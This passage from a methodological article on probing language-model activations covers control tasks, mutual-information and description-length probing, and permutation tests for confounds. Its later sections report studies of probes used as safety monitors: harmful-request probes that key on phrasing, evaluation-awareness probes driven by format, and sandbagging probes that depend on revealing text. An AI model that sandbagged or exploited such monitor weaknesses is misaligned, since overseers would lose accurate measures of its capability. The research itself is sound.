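Prompting had the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which should mean that it learns the most by itself. But on the untrained model, which had random weights, it learned almost nothing. It scored 13.1% on the real tags, compared with 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag. Every method was also less accurate on the random tags with the untrained model than with the trained one. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

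Defenders of control tasks can accept this. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags from ELMo's first layer but about 65% from its second, and suggested that words are easier to identify in the first. On this reading, control accuracy measures how much a given probe could gain by memorising words from given activations, so it should change with the activations. The low selectivity of prompting also makes sense, because the learned vectors influence the whole trained network, which can then help with memorising. But selectivity then no longer isolates the probe's own capacity, which was its original purpose.

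### Information, description length and conditional probing

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a property and learning it. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. Half the problems in the invented example need case analysis, so H(T) is 1 bit. Knowing whether a problem is hard reduces this to 0.81 bits, so difficulty carries 0.19 bits of information about case analysis. A probe's expected log loss, −log₂ of the probability it gives the true label, cannot be lower than H(T | R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and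 colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They also object that maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language partly means memorising facts about words.

A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the label than the text does. If different texts always produce different activations, the activations contain no less information either. Whether a problem needs case analysis depends only on its text, so by this measure any layer that keeps texts distinct holds the same information about it, even in an untrained model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence of their argument and suggest instead studying how easily a probe can extract the information.

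They also propose a baseline called a control function, which replaces the activation R with something simpler, c(R), such as a fixed vector for the word. The gain is I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)). For part-of-speech tags, the estimated gain of multilingual BERT, an early transformer, over fixed word vectors was positive in only five of 11 languages. It was 0.16 bits out of 3.61 in English and −0.13 bits in Turkish, although the true gain cannot be negative. As *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also explains, the error in the estimate is the difference between how far the two probes fall short of the best possible predictor. The estimate is therefore reliable only if they fall short by similar amounts.

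Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a measure of how easy extraction is. They count the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides refit the same probe after each block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | activations, probe fitted on all earlier blocks).

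Here t₁ is the size of the first block and K the number of possible labels. For case analysis, the first 40 labels would take 1 bit each to encode. If a probe fitted on them gives the next problem's true label a probability of 0.8, that label takes 0.32 bits. If it gives 0.5, the label still takes 1 bit, and a confident mistake takes more. The total number of bits is small when a few examples are enough to learn the property.

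At ELMo's embedding layer, an MLP scored higher on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the description length, the amount of data needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% with trained ELMo and 95.7% with an untrained version, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs at the embedding layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter description length in all ten.

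Cleaner data may achieve much of what description length does. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found many training items repeated in edge probing test sets. When they removed the test items that a probe could solve by lookup, accuracy fell more for untrained models than for trained ones in 11 of 17 datasets. In one, a linear probe lost 12% of its accuracy on BERT and 25% on an untrained copy. They argue that, with these items removed, ordinary probes can distinguish trained models from untrained ones. But description length would not control for difficulty, since a probe might learn to detect hard problems from very few examples.

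Conditional probing deals with a known confound more directly. The usual comparison subtracts the score of a baseline B from the score of the activations. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead give the baseline to both probes:

conditional score = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is a probe's performance, [B; h] joins the baseline and the activation into one vector, and [B; 0] has zeros in place of the activation. With log loss as the measure, this estimates how many bits the activation adds to B for a given type of probe. Unlike mutual information, it can differ between layers that hold the same information in different forms. Hewitt and colleagues took the embedding layer as B. In ELMo, the second layer's shortfall on part of speech shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of it concerned information already available from the embeddings.

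The method helps with the ambiguous 75% from the case-analysis example. If B is difficulty, and the probe detects case analysis itself but errs on a quarter of every cell, both are 75% accurate and subtracting their scores gives zero. Difficulty and the probe point to the same label on 250 of the 400 problems, and that label is right for 225 of them. They disagree on the other 150, where the combined prediction is a guess. Combining them leaves accuracy at (225 + 75) / 400 = 75%, but raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.84 and lowers the remaining uncertainty from 0.81 to 0.67 bits. The choice of score therefore matters, because accuracy doesn't show this gain. A probe that detected only difficulty would add nothing. A positive result also depends on how well B measures difficulty, since the activations may simply contain a better estimate of difficulty.

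### Untrained models, embeddings and text

An untrained model has the same architecture as the model under study but random weights. Its activations still reflect which words are present, so a probe can do well on them. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) uses a randomly weighted Mistral-7B as the control for probes that classify text by genre, and treats a better score on the trained model as evidence against spurious correlations. This overstates what the comparison shows, because training also makes activations more informative about topic, style and difficulty, so a probe that relies on these confounds would also score better on the trained model.

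The embedding layer and a text-only classifier are usually harder to beat. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports several baselines for a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a description expresses:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Shuffled training labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the embedding layer | 54.5 |
| Classifier on weighted word counts | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

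The probe's accuracy is 53 points higher than the shuffled-label baseline but only 9 points higher than the word-count baseline. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to reach most of the probe's accuracy, which would not have been clear from the shuffled-label comparison.

A text-only classifier should be trained and tested on the same items as the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe prompts, does this and tries four inputs: single words, single words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. It uses the best of them, the character sequences, as the baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses character sequences, and adds a probe on activations randomly compressed to 64 dimensions to check how much of the information survives.

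A probe can beat a text-only classifier and still rely on surface features. A word-count classifier trained on 320 problems may never learn that "modulus" and "absolute value" can mean the same thing, whereas a language model has learned this from its training data. A probe for case analysis could therefore beat the classifier by recognising the topic more reliably.

Scores for different properties are hard to compare even with good baselines. If a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.90 for case analysis but only 0.75 for whether a problem needs proof by contradiction, the activations may encode case analysis more clearly, or the proof labels may contain more errors or need more examples to learn. In the emotion study, accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 training examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320, with the same activations. Subtracting control accuracy does not put two properties on a common scale,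 as the negative selectivities in Wang and colleagues' results show. Comparing layers or models on one property is safer because the labels and training set can stay the same.

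## Permutation tests

A permutation test compares a probe's score with the scores the same procedure gets on shuffled labels. It uses hundreds or thousands of shuffles to measure how high a score can get by chance, whereas selectivity can be computed from a single set of random labels. The result is a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if a null hypothesis is true. With an ordinary shuffle, the null hypothesis is only that the labels are unrelated to the activations, so rejecting it does not rule out confounds.

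### Exchangeability and the p-value

Random variables are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but dependent variables can be too. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of two bits that equal (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each and (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the bits doesn't change these probabilities, even though each bit carries information about the other.

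For the case-analysis probe, the null hypothesis is that the labels are exchangeable when the activations are held fixed. Any way of handing out the 200 "case analysis" labels among the 400 problems would then have been as likely as the real one. The test has five steps:

1. Run the whole pipeline on the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels of all items, in training and test sets alike, and leave the activations in place.
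3. Run the whole pipeline again on the shuffled labels, including any choice of penalty or layer, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as good as the real one) / (1 + B).

If the null hypothesis is true, the real labels are one more random arrangement, and the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 999 shuffles, it ranks first one time in 1,000, which is the p-value the formula gives. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the test is valid for any score chosen in advance. A badly chosen score makes real effects harder to detect but doesn't produce extra false positives.

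The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real arrangement. Without it, p can be zero, and *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that the test then rejects true null hypotheses too often. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the test rejects whenever at most one shuffled score reaches the real one, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%, when the null hypothesis is true. The error matters most when there are many tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. Probing studies that test many layers, tokens and properties have the same problem on a smaller scale.

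The number of shuffles also limits how small p can be. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) probed five sets of text representations for the state of mind a sentence expresses, measured as a continuous score and as one of seven categories. Each of the ten tests used 200 shuffles and gave p = 1/201 = 0.00498, the smallest possible value. Yet the share of variance explained for the continuous score ranged from 0.632 to 0.791. The p-values show that no shuffle matched the real result, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is.

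### Searching over layers

Suppose a probe for case analysis is useless and its held-out predictions for the 400 problems are no better than coin tosses. Its accuracy then has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. At a single layer, it exceeds 54.1% only 5% of the time. But if a researcher tries 40 layers and their errors are independent, the best layer averages 50 + 2.16 × 2.5 = 55.4%, where 2.16 is the expected maximum of 40 standard normal draws. There is an 87% chance that at least one layer exceeds 54.1%.

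A valid test has to repeat the search over layers after every shuffle. For each shuffle, the researcher fits probes at all 40 layers and keeps the best score, then compares the best score on the real labels with these shuffled scores. The shuffled scores average about 55%, and the real score has to reach about 57.5% for p to fall below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by 40, would give nearly the same cutoff in this case. In a real model, though, the errors of neighbouring layers are correlated, so the best chance score among 40 layers is lower and Bonferroni, which ignores the correlation, is too strict. The permutation test accounts for the correlation because all layers receive the same shuffled labels. It also works for searches over tokens, penalties and ways of fitting the probe. If the researcher chose the layer on separate data, the search need not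 be repeated for each shuffle.

One of Zhao's five sets of representations came from layer 24 of a Qwen model. Zhao had picked this layer in an earlier sweep, partly because the state-of-mind scores were easy to decode there, but did not repeat the sweep for the shuffles. Skipping this step hardly matters here, since the real score was far above the shuffled ones, but it could make a weak result statistically significant.

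Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probed four models for whether an answer to a medical question was correct. For each model and writing style, they reported the layer with the best test score. They also trained a probe on shuffled labels as a sanity check, but a p-value for the best layer would require many shuffles, with the best layer chosen again for each one. Choosing the layer by its test score probably inflates that score only slightly in this study, because a median of eight layers had confidence intervals that overlapped the best layer's.

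### Shuffling by group

An ordinary permutation test shuffles the labels of individual items, which assumes that the items are independent. In the earlier example, there are 20 templates, each with 20 problems that share a label. If the researcher holds out whole templates, a useless probe that gives every problem from a template the same prediction will get each template entirely right or entirely wrong. Its accuracy then depends on 20 independent outcomes instead of 400 and has a standard deviation of 11 points. Shuffling the labels of individual problems mixes labels within templates and produces scores with a standard deviation of only about 2.5 points. An accuracy of 60% would therefore seem to be four standard deviations above chance when it is less than one.

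The solution is to shuffle labels among whole templates, though this can leave few possible arrangements. With six templates, three of each kind, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so p cannot be lower than 1/20.

When every group contains both labels, a permutation test should shuffle labels only within groups. Mishra and colleagues paired each question with one correct and one wrong answer. They kept each pair on the same side of the split and resampled pairs together when computing confidence intervals, because treating the two answers as independent would have made the intervals too narrow. A permutation test on such data would swap the two labels for each question with probability 1/2, independently of the other questions.

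Some data have more than one kind of grouping, such as by question and by token position. The within-position control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, described earlier, keeps all activations from one question in the same fold. But it shuffles the labels at each token position independently, which breaks up any runs of successes within a question. Activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so a p-value from many such shuffles would probably be too small. The control probes also reuse the penalty chosen for the real labels, whereas a full permutation test would choose it again for each shuffle. The paper uses the control to estimate how much position contributes, not to compute a p-value, so these problems matter less.

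### Shuffling within levels of difficulty

The difficulty-only classifier from the case-analysis example labels 75% of the problems correctly, which is (75 − 50) / 2.5 = 10 standard deviations above chance. With 9,999 shuffles, p would be 0.0001, and more shuffles would make it smaller. The test correctly rejects the null hypothesis that the classifier's input is unrelated to the labels. But the classifier has information about case analysis only through difficulty, and this can't be inferred from the p-value.

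A restricted permutation test has a more useful null hypothesis, that the activations are unrelated to case analysis among problems of the same difficulty. The researcher shuffles labels separately within the 200 hard problems and the 200 easy ones, so every shuffle leaves 150 hard problems and 50 easy ones labeled "case analysis". The difficulty-only classifier is always correct on 150 hard and 150 easy problems, or 300 of the 400, so every shuffled score equals the real score of 75%. With B shuffles, p = (1 + B) / (1 + B) = 1.

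The choice of score affects what this test can detect. Suppose the activations encode difficulty perfectly and also contain a signal for case analysis that is wrong for a quarter of the problems in every cell of the table. As calculated earlier, a probe that combines the two gets 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.84. After a restricted shuffle, only difficulty still predicts the labels, so a refitted probe gets about 75% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.75. A test based on accuracy would miss the signal, while one based on AUROC would detect it.

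Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, describes this method for medical classifiers, following earlier work by others. The motivating example is a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease from a phone's motion sensor. If most patients in the data are men and most healthy participants are women, the classifier can do well by recognising sex from the way people walk. In Chaibub Neto's simulations, the restricted test distinguished three situations:

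| Simulated data | AUROC on real labels | AUROC on restricted shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Features reflect disease and a strong confound | about 0.98 | centred near 0.9 |
| Features reflect only the confound | about 0.75 | similar to the real score |
| Features reflect disease, no confounding | above 0.8 | centred at 0.5 |

In the first case, p was below 0.0001, so the classifier had learned something about the disease despite the confounding. In the second, p was 0.59.

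### Measuring the confound's contribution

It is tempting to read the average restricted score as the part of the performance that comes from the confound, and Chaibub Neto proposed doing so. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, later showed that this is biased. They take a linear model with a feature X, a label Y and a confound A, all scaled to have variance 1. The average covariance between the feature and the shuffled labels is

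θ(XA) θ(AY) + θ(XY) θ(AY)²,

where θ(XA) is the confound's direct effect on the feature, θ(XY) is the label's direct effect on the feature, and θ(AY) is the association between confound and label. The first term is the confound's contribution. The second comes from the label's own effect, and it appears because restricted shuffles preserve the association between label and confound.

The case-analysis example shows the size of this bias. If the activations encode case analysis perfectly and contain no other information about difficulty, the probe is 100% accurate on the real labels. After a restricted shuffle, 75% of the hard problems are labeled "case analysis" and the probe predicts that label for 75% of them, but the labels and predictions now match only by chance. They agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the hard problems, and likewise for the easy ones. The average restricted score is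 therefore 12.5 points above chance, even though the probe does not use difficulty.

The bias also undermines a second test that Chaibub Neto proposed, which concludes that a classifier has learned the confound if the restricted scores average above chance. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) applied this test to simulated data in which the confound had no effect on the features. The test still gave a positive result when the label and the confound were correlated strongly enough. Chaibub Neto's own simulations without confounding could not have revealed this problem because they kept the label and the confound uncorrelated. The p-value from the restricted test itself is still valid for its own null hypothesis.

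### Confounds with many values

Shuffling within groups is simple when the confound has two values, but difficulty is usually a number, such as the share of attempts that fail. Researchers can sort problems into bins and shuffle within each bin, but *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) points out that the test then loses its guarantee. If "hard" covers failure rates from 50% to 100%, the problems near 100% may need case analysis more often than those near 50%. Shuffling within the bin removes this relationship, so a probe that detects only difficulty can still score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

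Narrower bins help, but each contains fewer problems. Controlling for several confounds at once makes this worse, because each group must then be a combination of their values. With five levels of difficulty, four of prompt length and five sources, the 400 problems are divided among 100 groups, an average of four per group. Groups in which all problems have the same label contribute nothing to the test.

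Berrett and colleagues avoid bins by making some shuffles more likely than others. Applied to case analysis, their test needs an estimate of q, the probability of each label at a given difficulty. It then draws each arrangement of the labels with probability proportional to

q(label of problem 1 | its difficulty) × … × q(label of problem n | its difficulty).

Suppose one of two problems needs case analysis, and their difficulties imply probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 of needing it. The probability that only the harder problem needs it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the probability that only the easier one does is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The harder problem therefore gets the label in 0.56 / 0.62 = 90% of shuffles. Shuffling this way preserves the relationship between labels and difficulty without binning the problems.

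The test is exactly valid if q is correct, and Berrett and colleagues prove an upper limit on the excess false positives when q is only approximate. Some assumption of this kind is necessary for continuous variables because, by a theorem of Shah and Peters that they cite, no test of this null hypothesis can control false positives for every distribution and still detect any alternative better than guessing.

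Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, applies the method to the predictions of a classifier that has already been fitted. The tests need only the labels, the predictions and the confound's values, so nobody has to refit the classifier. They come in two versions:

- The full confounder test has the null hypothesis that, among items with the same confound value, the predictions are unrelated to the label. Rejecting it means that the confound alone does not explain the performance.
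- The partial confounder test has the null hypothesis that, among items with the same label, the predictions are unrelated to the confound. Rejecting it means that the predictions are biased by the confound.

For a classifier that uses only difficulty, the tests would reject the second null hypothesis but not the first. For a probe that detects case analysis and makes errors equally often on hard and easy problems, they would reject only the first. They would reject both for a probe that responds to both case analysis and difficulty. Spisak considers the partial test more useful in practice, since the usual concern in medicine is whether a model has any bias. But the full test is the relevant one for the claim that a property is decodable beyond its confounds.

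Spisak also criticises Chaibub Neto's approach for failing to control false positives. This criticism is fair for the test of whether a classifier has learned the confound, but not for shuffling labels within a confound's categories, which Berrett and colleagues describe as a simple and well-known solution.

### A permutation test for benchmark contamination

Braun's study of contamination shows that a valid test can be hard to build even when the researcher knows about the confounds. It uses a probe to separate benchmark items that may have been in the training data from reference items believed to be absent from it. Successful separation is evidence of memorisation if the two sets differ only in whether the model has seen them, but if they also differ in topic or style, an ordinary permutation test will detect those differences instead.

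Braun therefore requires that nobody could tell the two sets apart from the text alone if there were no contamination. The only way to guarantee this is to split one pool of items at random before training and put one half in the training data. A set newly written to match the benchmark can come close, as can a held-out part of the same training corpus. Sets from different periods or websites generally fail. Braun tested this with a classifier that used surface features, such as character sequences and text length, and how predictable the text was to another language model. The classifier separated the two sets in WikiMIA, which come from different periods, with an accuracy of about 0.86. On training and held-out texts from the Pile, its accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52.

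Braun's ridge regression makes the permutation test fast, as mentioned earlier, because the held-out predictions can be written as

û = Πy,

where y holds the labels and the matrix Π depends only on the activations, the folds and the penalty. The researcher computes Π once per layer and then multiplies it by each set of shuffled labels, which gives exactly the predictions of a refitted probe. With 1,000 items in each set and activations of 2,048 numbers, computing Π took 6.5 seconds and each shuffle took 1.19 milliseconds. For 2,000 shuffles, that is 2.4 seconds instead of an estimated 1.9 hours. The shortcut keeps the penalty fixed, however, so if the real labels were used to choose it, that choice remains outside the shuffle.

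Braun also tried an item bootstrap, which resamples the items but keeps the fitted probe. This measures how much the score depends on the items used for evaluation, but not how much the probe would change with different training data. In simulations without contamination, the bootstrap had a false positive rate of 3.0% to 8.7%, compared with a target of 5%. The permutation test, which refits the probe, had a rate of 2.0% to 2.5%.

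#### False positives from the control features

The obvious way to control for surface differences is to subtract the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's accuracy and test the largest difference over all layers. Braun simulated data with surface differences but no contamination and varied the number of surface features:

| Number of surface features | Surface classifier's accuracy | False positives with the largest difference | False positives with the depth contrast |
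|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 98.8% | 2.5% |

The larger feature sets separated the two groups equally well in principle, but they made the surface classifier less accurate because it had more weights to estimate from the same number of items. Subtracting its accuracy from the probe's then removed too little. Shuffling the labels could not correct for this, because it also removes the surface differences between the groups. Both the probe and the surface classifier fall to chance on shuffled labels, so the difference in their accuracy disappears.

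The depth contrast in the last column does not require subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy. It is a weighted sum of the probe's accuracy at each layer, with weights that add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every layer would not change it. The test therefore measures whether separation changes with depth, not how high it is overall.

#### The placebo baseline

The contrast can also mislead, because surface differences can become easier or harder to decode with depth. When Braun made them 50% easier to decode in the later layers of a simulated model, the test gave false positives 71.7% of the time. When they became harder to decode in a second simulation, the test lost all its power to detect contamination.

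To correct for this, Braun sets aside half of the reference items and splits them by a surface feature, the method behind the layer profiles described earlier. A probe for this split gives a placebo baseline, and the test subtracts the baseline's accuracy at each layer:

T = Σ w(ℓ) × [accuracy(ℓ) − placebo accuracy(ℓ)].

Braun chooses the split so that the placebo groups are about as easy to separate at the embedding layer as the real sets. This correction lowered the false positive rate in the first simulation from 71.7% to 5.0%. The comparison and the baseline need equal numbers of items, because probe accuracy depends on sample size. In one simulation, a baseline with half as many items raised the false positive rate from 6.7% to 21.7%. The reference set must therefore be twice as large as the suspect set.

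#### Results on real models

Braun ran six audits on two small Pythia models. The four that used Pile texts found no sign of contamination, with p-values from 0.94 to 1.00. The two that used WikiMIA were inconclusive because the sets were too easy to tell apart by their surface features.

A stronger test used versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers had deliberately added a random part of the PIQA benchmark to the training data, with either 7 or 50 copies of each item. The remaining items served as the reference set, so the two sets were exchangeable by design. Braun probed both the full text of each item and a short prefix:

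| Copies in training data | Text probed | p with the baseline held fixed | p with the baseline's variance included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full text | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Prefix | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full text | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Prefix | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The one significant result (p = 0.0075) was suspicious for three reasons. It came from the model with fewer copies, the statistic had the opposite sign when the probe used the prefix of the same items, and the result was significant only after subtracting the placebo baseline.

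That baseline depends on a random split of the reference items, but the permutation test treated it as a fixed number. When Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores used to judge the result. Braun accounted for this variation by adding random noise with the baseline's standard deviation to each shuffled score, and p rose to 0.0745.

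A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result about 2.4 standard deviations above the average shuffled score. In this audit, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the shuffled scores, so including the baseline's variation makes the distribution √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times as wide. The result is then about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, for a p-value of about 0.07.

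The mistake is similar to not repeating a layer search for each shuffle, since in both cases the test leaves out variation from a step that used the data. Braun's simulations did not reveal it because they split the reference items by the same variable that made the texts differ. With real texts, the researcher has to guess which surface feature matters, and a poor guess makes the split almost arbitrary.

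The corrected p-value is still approximate. Braun assumes that the baseline's error is normally distributed and independent of the shuffled scores, although both come from overlapping reference items. Eight seeds also give only a rough estimate of that error's size. The lack of a significant result is not strong evidence against memorisation. In the simulations, the test detected contamination 80% of the time only when contamination raised accuracy by about one to two percentage points between the embedding layer and the best layer. Those simulations did not include the extra noise from the baseline.

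## Probes that read format, source or wording

Braun could not draw conclusions from the WikiMIA texts because the two sets came from different periods and were easy to tell apart. Probing studies often create the same problem by taking the examples for each label from a different dataset, as the study of reasoning types did. Texts from different datasets differ in length, layout, vocabulary and topic, and a probe can use any of these to identify the dataset and therefore the label.

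Suppose the 200 problems that need case analysis came from a competition archive and the other 200 from a school textbook. A probe that detected only difficulty would still be limited to 75% accuracy, but one that detected the archive's style could reach 100%. Testing on unseen problems from the same two sources would not reveal that the probe relied on style. A restricted permutation test could not reveal it either, because all problems from a source share a label, so shuffling labels within each source changes nothing.

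### Harmful requests and their phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found this problem in probes for harmful requests. Researchers usually train such probes on harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. The probes classified unseen prompts from the same datasets with over 98% accuracy, but a naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases exceeded 95% for most pairs of datasets.

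To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Phrasing therefore had a large effect on how the probes classified harmless requests.

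The recovery after rephrasing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probes tended to classify any unfamiliar prompt as harmless. In a separate test on new datasets, they correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts but only 0% to 43% of the harmful ones.

These results do not show that the activations lack information about harm. When Wang and colleagues asked models from the same three families whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The probes could classify the training prompts without using that information, because none of the harmless prompts were phrased like the harmful ones.

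*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect. The AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A score that far below 0.5 means the probes still separated the two groups but ranked them in the wrong order, so the prompts must still have differed in some other way.

### Crossing format with context

In studies of whether models recognise tests, format and context usually go together, because test prompts come from benchmarks and real-use prompts from chats. Devbunova separated them by building four groups of prompts:

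- Tests in benchmark format were questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three benchmarks of school and exam questions.
- Real-use prompts in casual format were the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats with an assistant.
- Real-use prompts in benchmark format were ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or maths word problems. Messages that did not suit such a format were left out.
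- Tests in casual format were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogues.

Devbunova also matched the lengths of the first two groups by dividing the benchmark questions into 30 bins by number of characters and drawing the same number of chat messages for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts per group. The reformatted prompts were slightly longer than these, and the MuTual lines were shorter.

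The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One learned only from benchmark tests and casual real-use prompts, the usual practice in earlier work. The other learned from all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. At layer 24, they classified these shares of each group as tests:

| Group | Trained on two groups (%) | Trained on all four groups (%) |
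|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test, casual format | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real use, casual format | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The first probe classified prompts almost entirely by format. Rewriting chat messages as benchmark questions, while keeping the underlying requests the same, raised the share classified as tests from 0% to 94.5%. The result ranged from 94.3% to 94.6% across the layers reported.

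Two further checks support this explanation. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat messages in a formal tone but without a benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so the effect did not come from formality and probably did not come from DeepSeek's writing style. Some of the reformatted prompts had also accidentally included answers, which made the effect look smaller. The probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed the answers.

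The 94.5% should perhaps not count as errors, because nothing in a reformatted prompt indicates that its content came from a chat. A person shown a question with four options would also guess that it was a test. The result shows that format determines the probe's output, but it cannot show whether the model infers from the format that it is being tested, which would be reasonable.

The 7.2% figure has a different weakness, because each group still comes from its own source. A probe trained on all four groups could learn to recognise MuTual lines as one kind of "test" and benchmark questions as another. It could also learn to recognise the topics of ShareGPT chats, which the reformatted prompts keep. The prompts used to evaluate the probe came from the same sources as the training prompts, so they would not expose either shortcut. The MuTual lines are also a poor stand-in for casual tests,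 as Devbunova acknowledges, because the opening line of a dialogue has nothing that marks it as a test.

Devbunova's results on other benchmarks increase this doubt. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both are benchmarks of harmful requests. Devbunova concludes that the probes should not be used as general safety monitors. The result also suggests that the second probe had not learned to recognise tests in general.

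The experiment used only one model, but *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reused its prompts in 32 runs with other models and settings. In those runs, the models judged whether a prompt was a test, and no probes were used. The best AUROC on these crossed prompts was 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B's fell to 0.508 from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. Other models' judgements therefore also depend on format, but the finding about probes still comes only from Llama.

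The same paper reports that probes trained on another dataset kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when that dataset's prompts were reworded. This is a weaker test than Devbunova's because rewording doesn't change the content, so any difference in topic between the test prompts and real-use prompts would remain.

Researchers can also control for format by writing prompts in pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs, each matched on task, style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presented the task as a test and the other as a user's request. Matching removes many confounds, but some of the test versions explicitly mentioned a benchmark or test, and a probe could detect those words.

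Probes built from contrasting prompts do not always work on other data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used ten probes to predict when a model would emit a special marker. Four of them were directions taken from contrasting prompts, and each had a median AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56 across four benchmarks. One of these four reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, so testing it only there would have made it look successful.

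### Removing the textual evidence

Sometimes the property is explicit in the text. For example, a researcher can make a model sandbag (underperform on purpose) by telling it to in the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message. The model may then mention the instruction in its written reasoning. A probe could score well by detecting the instruction or the mention of it, but a monitor that reads the text could also detect either one.

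*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) measured how much probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias depend on text that reveals the behaviour. Filtering out the revealing tokens lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers note that such filtering is already standard when evaluating monitors that read a model's output.

On models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it, the probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluations, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging probe was therefore almost useless when the text did not mention sandbagging.

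Both methods could exaggerate the dependence on text. Filtering may discard tokens where the model represents its own behaviour as well as the words describing it. Training changes a model's activations, so a probe could fail on the trained models just because they represent sandbagging differently. But the methods have different weaknesses, and both gave large drops.

### When a word-based classifier comes close

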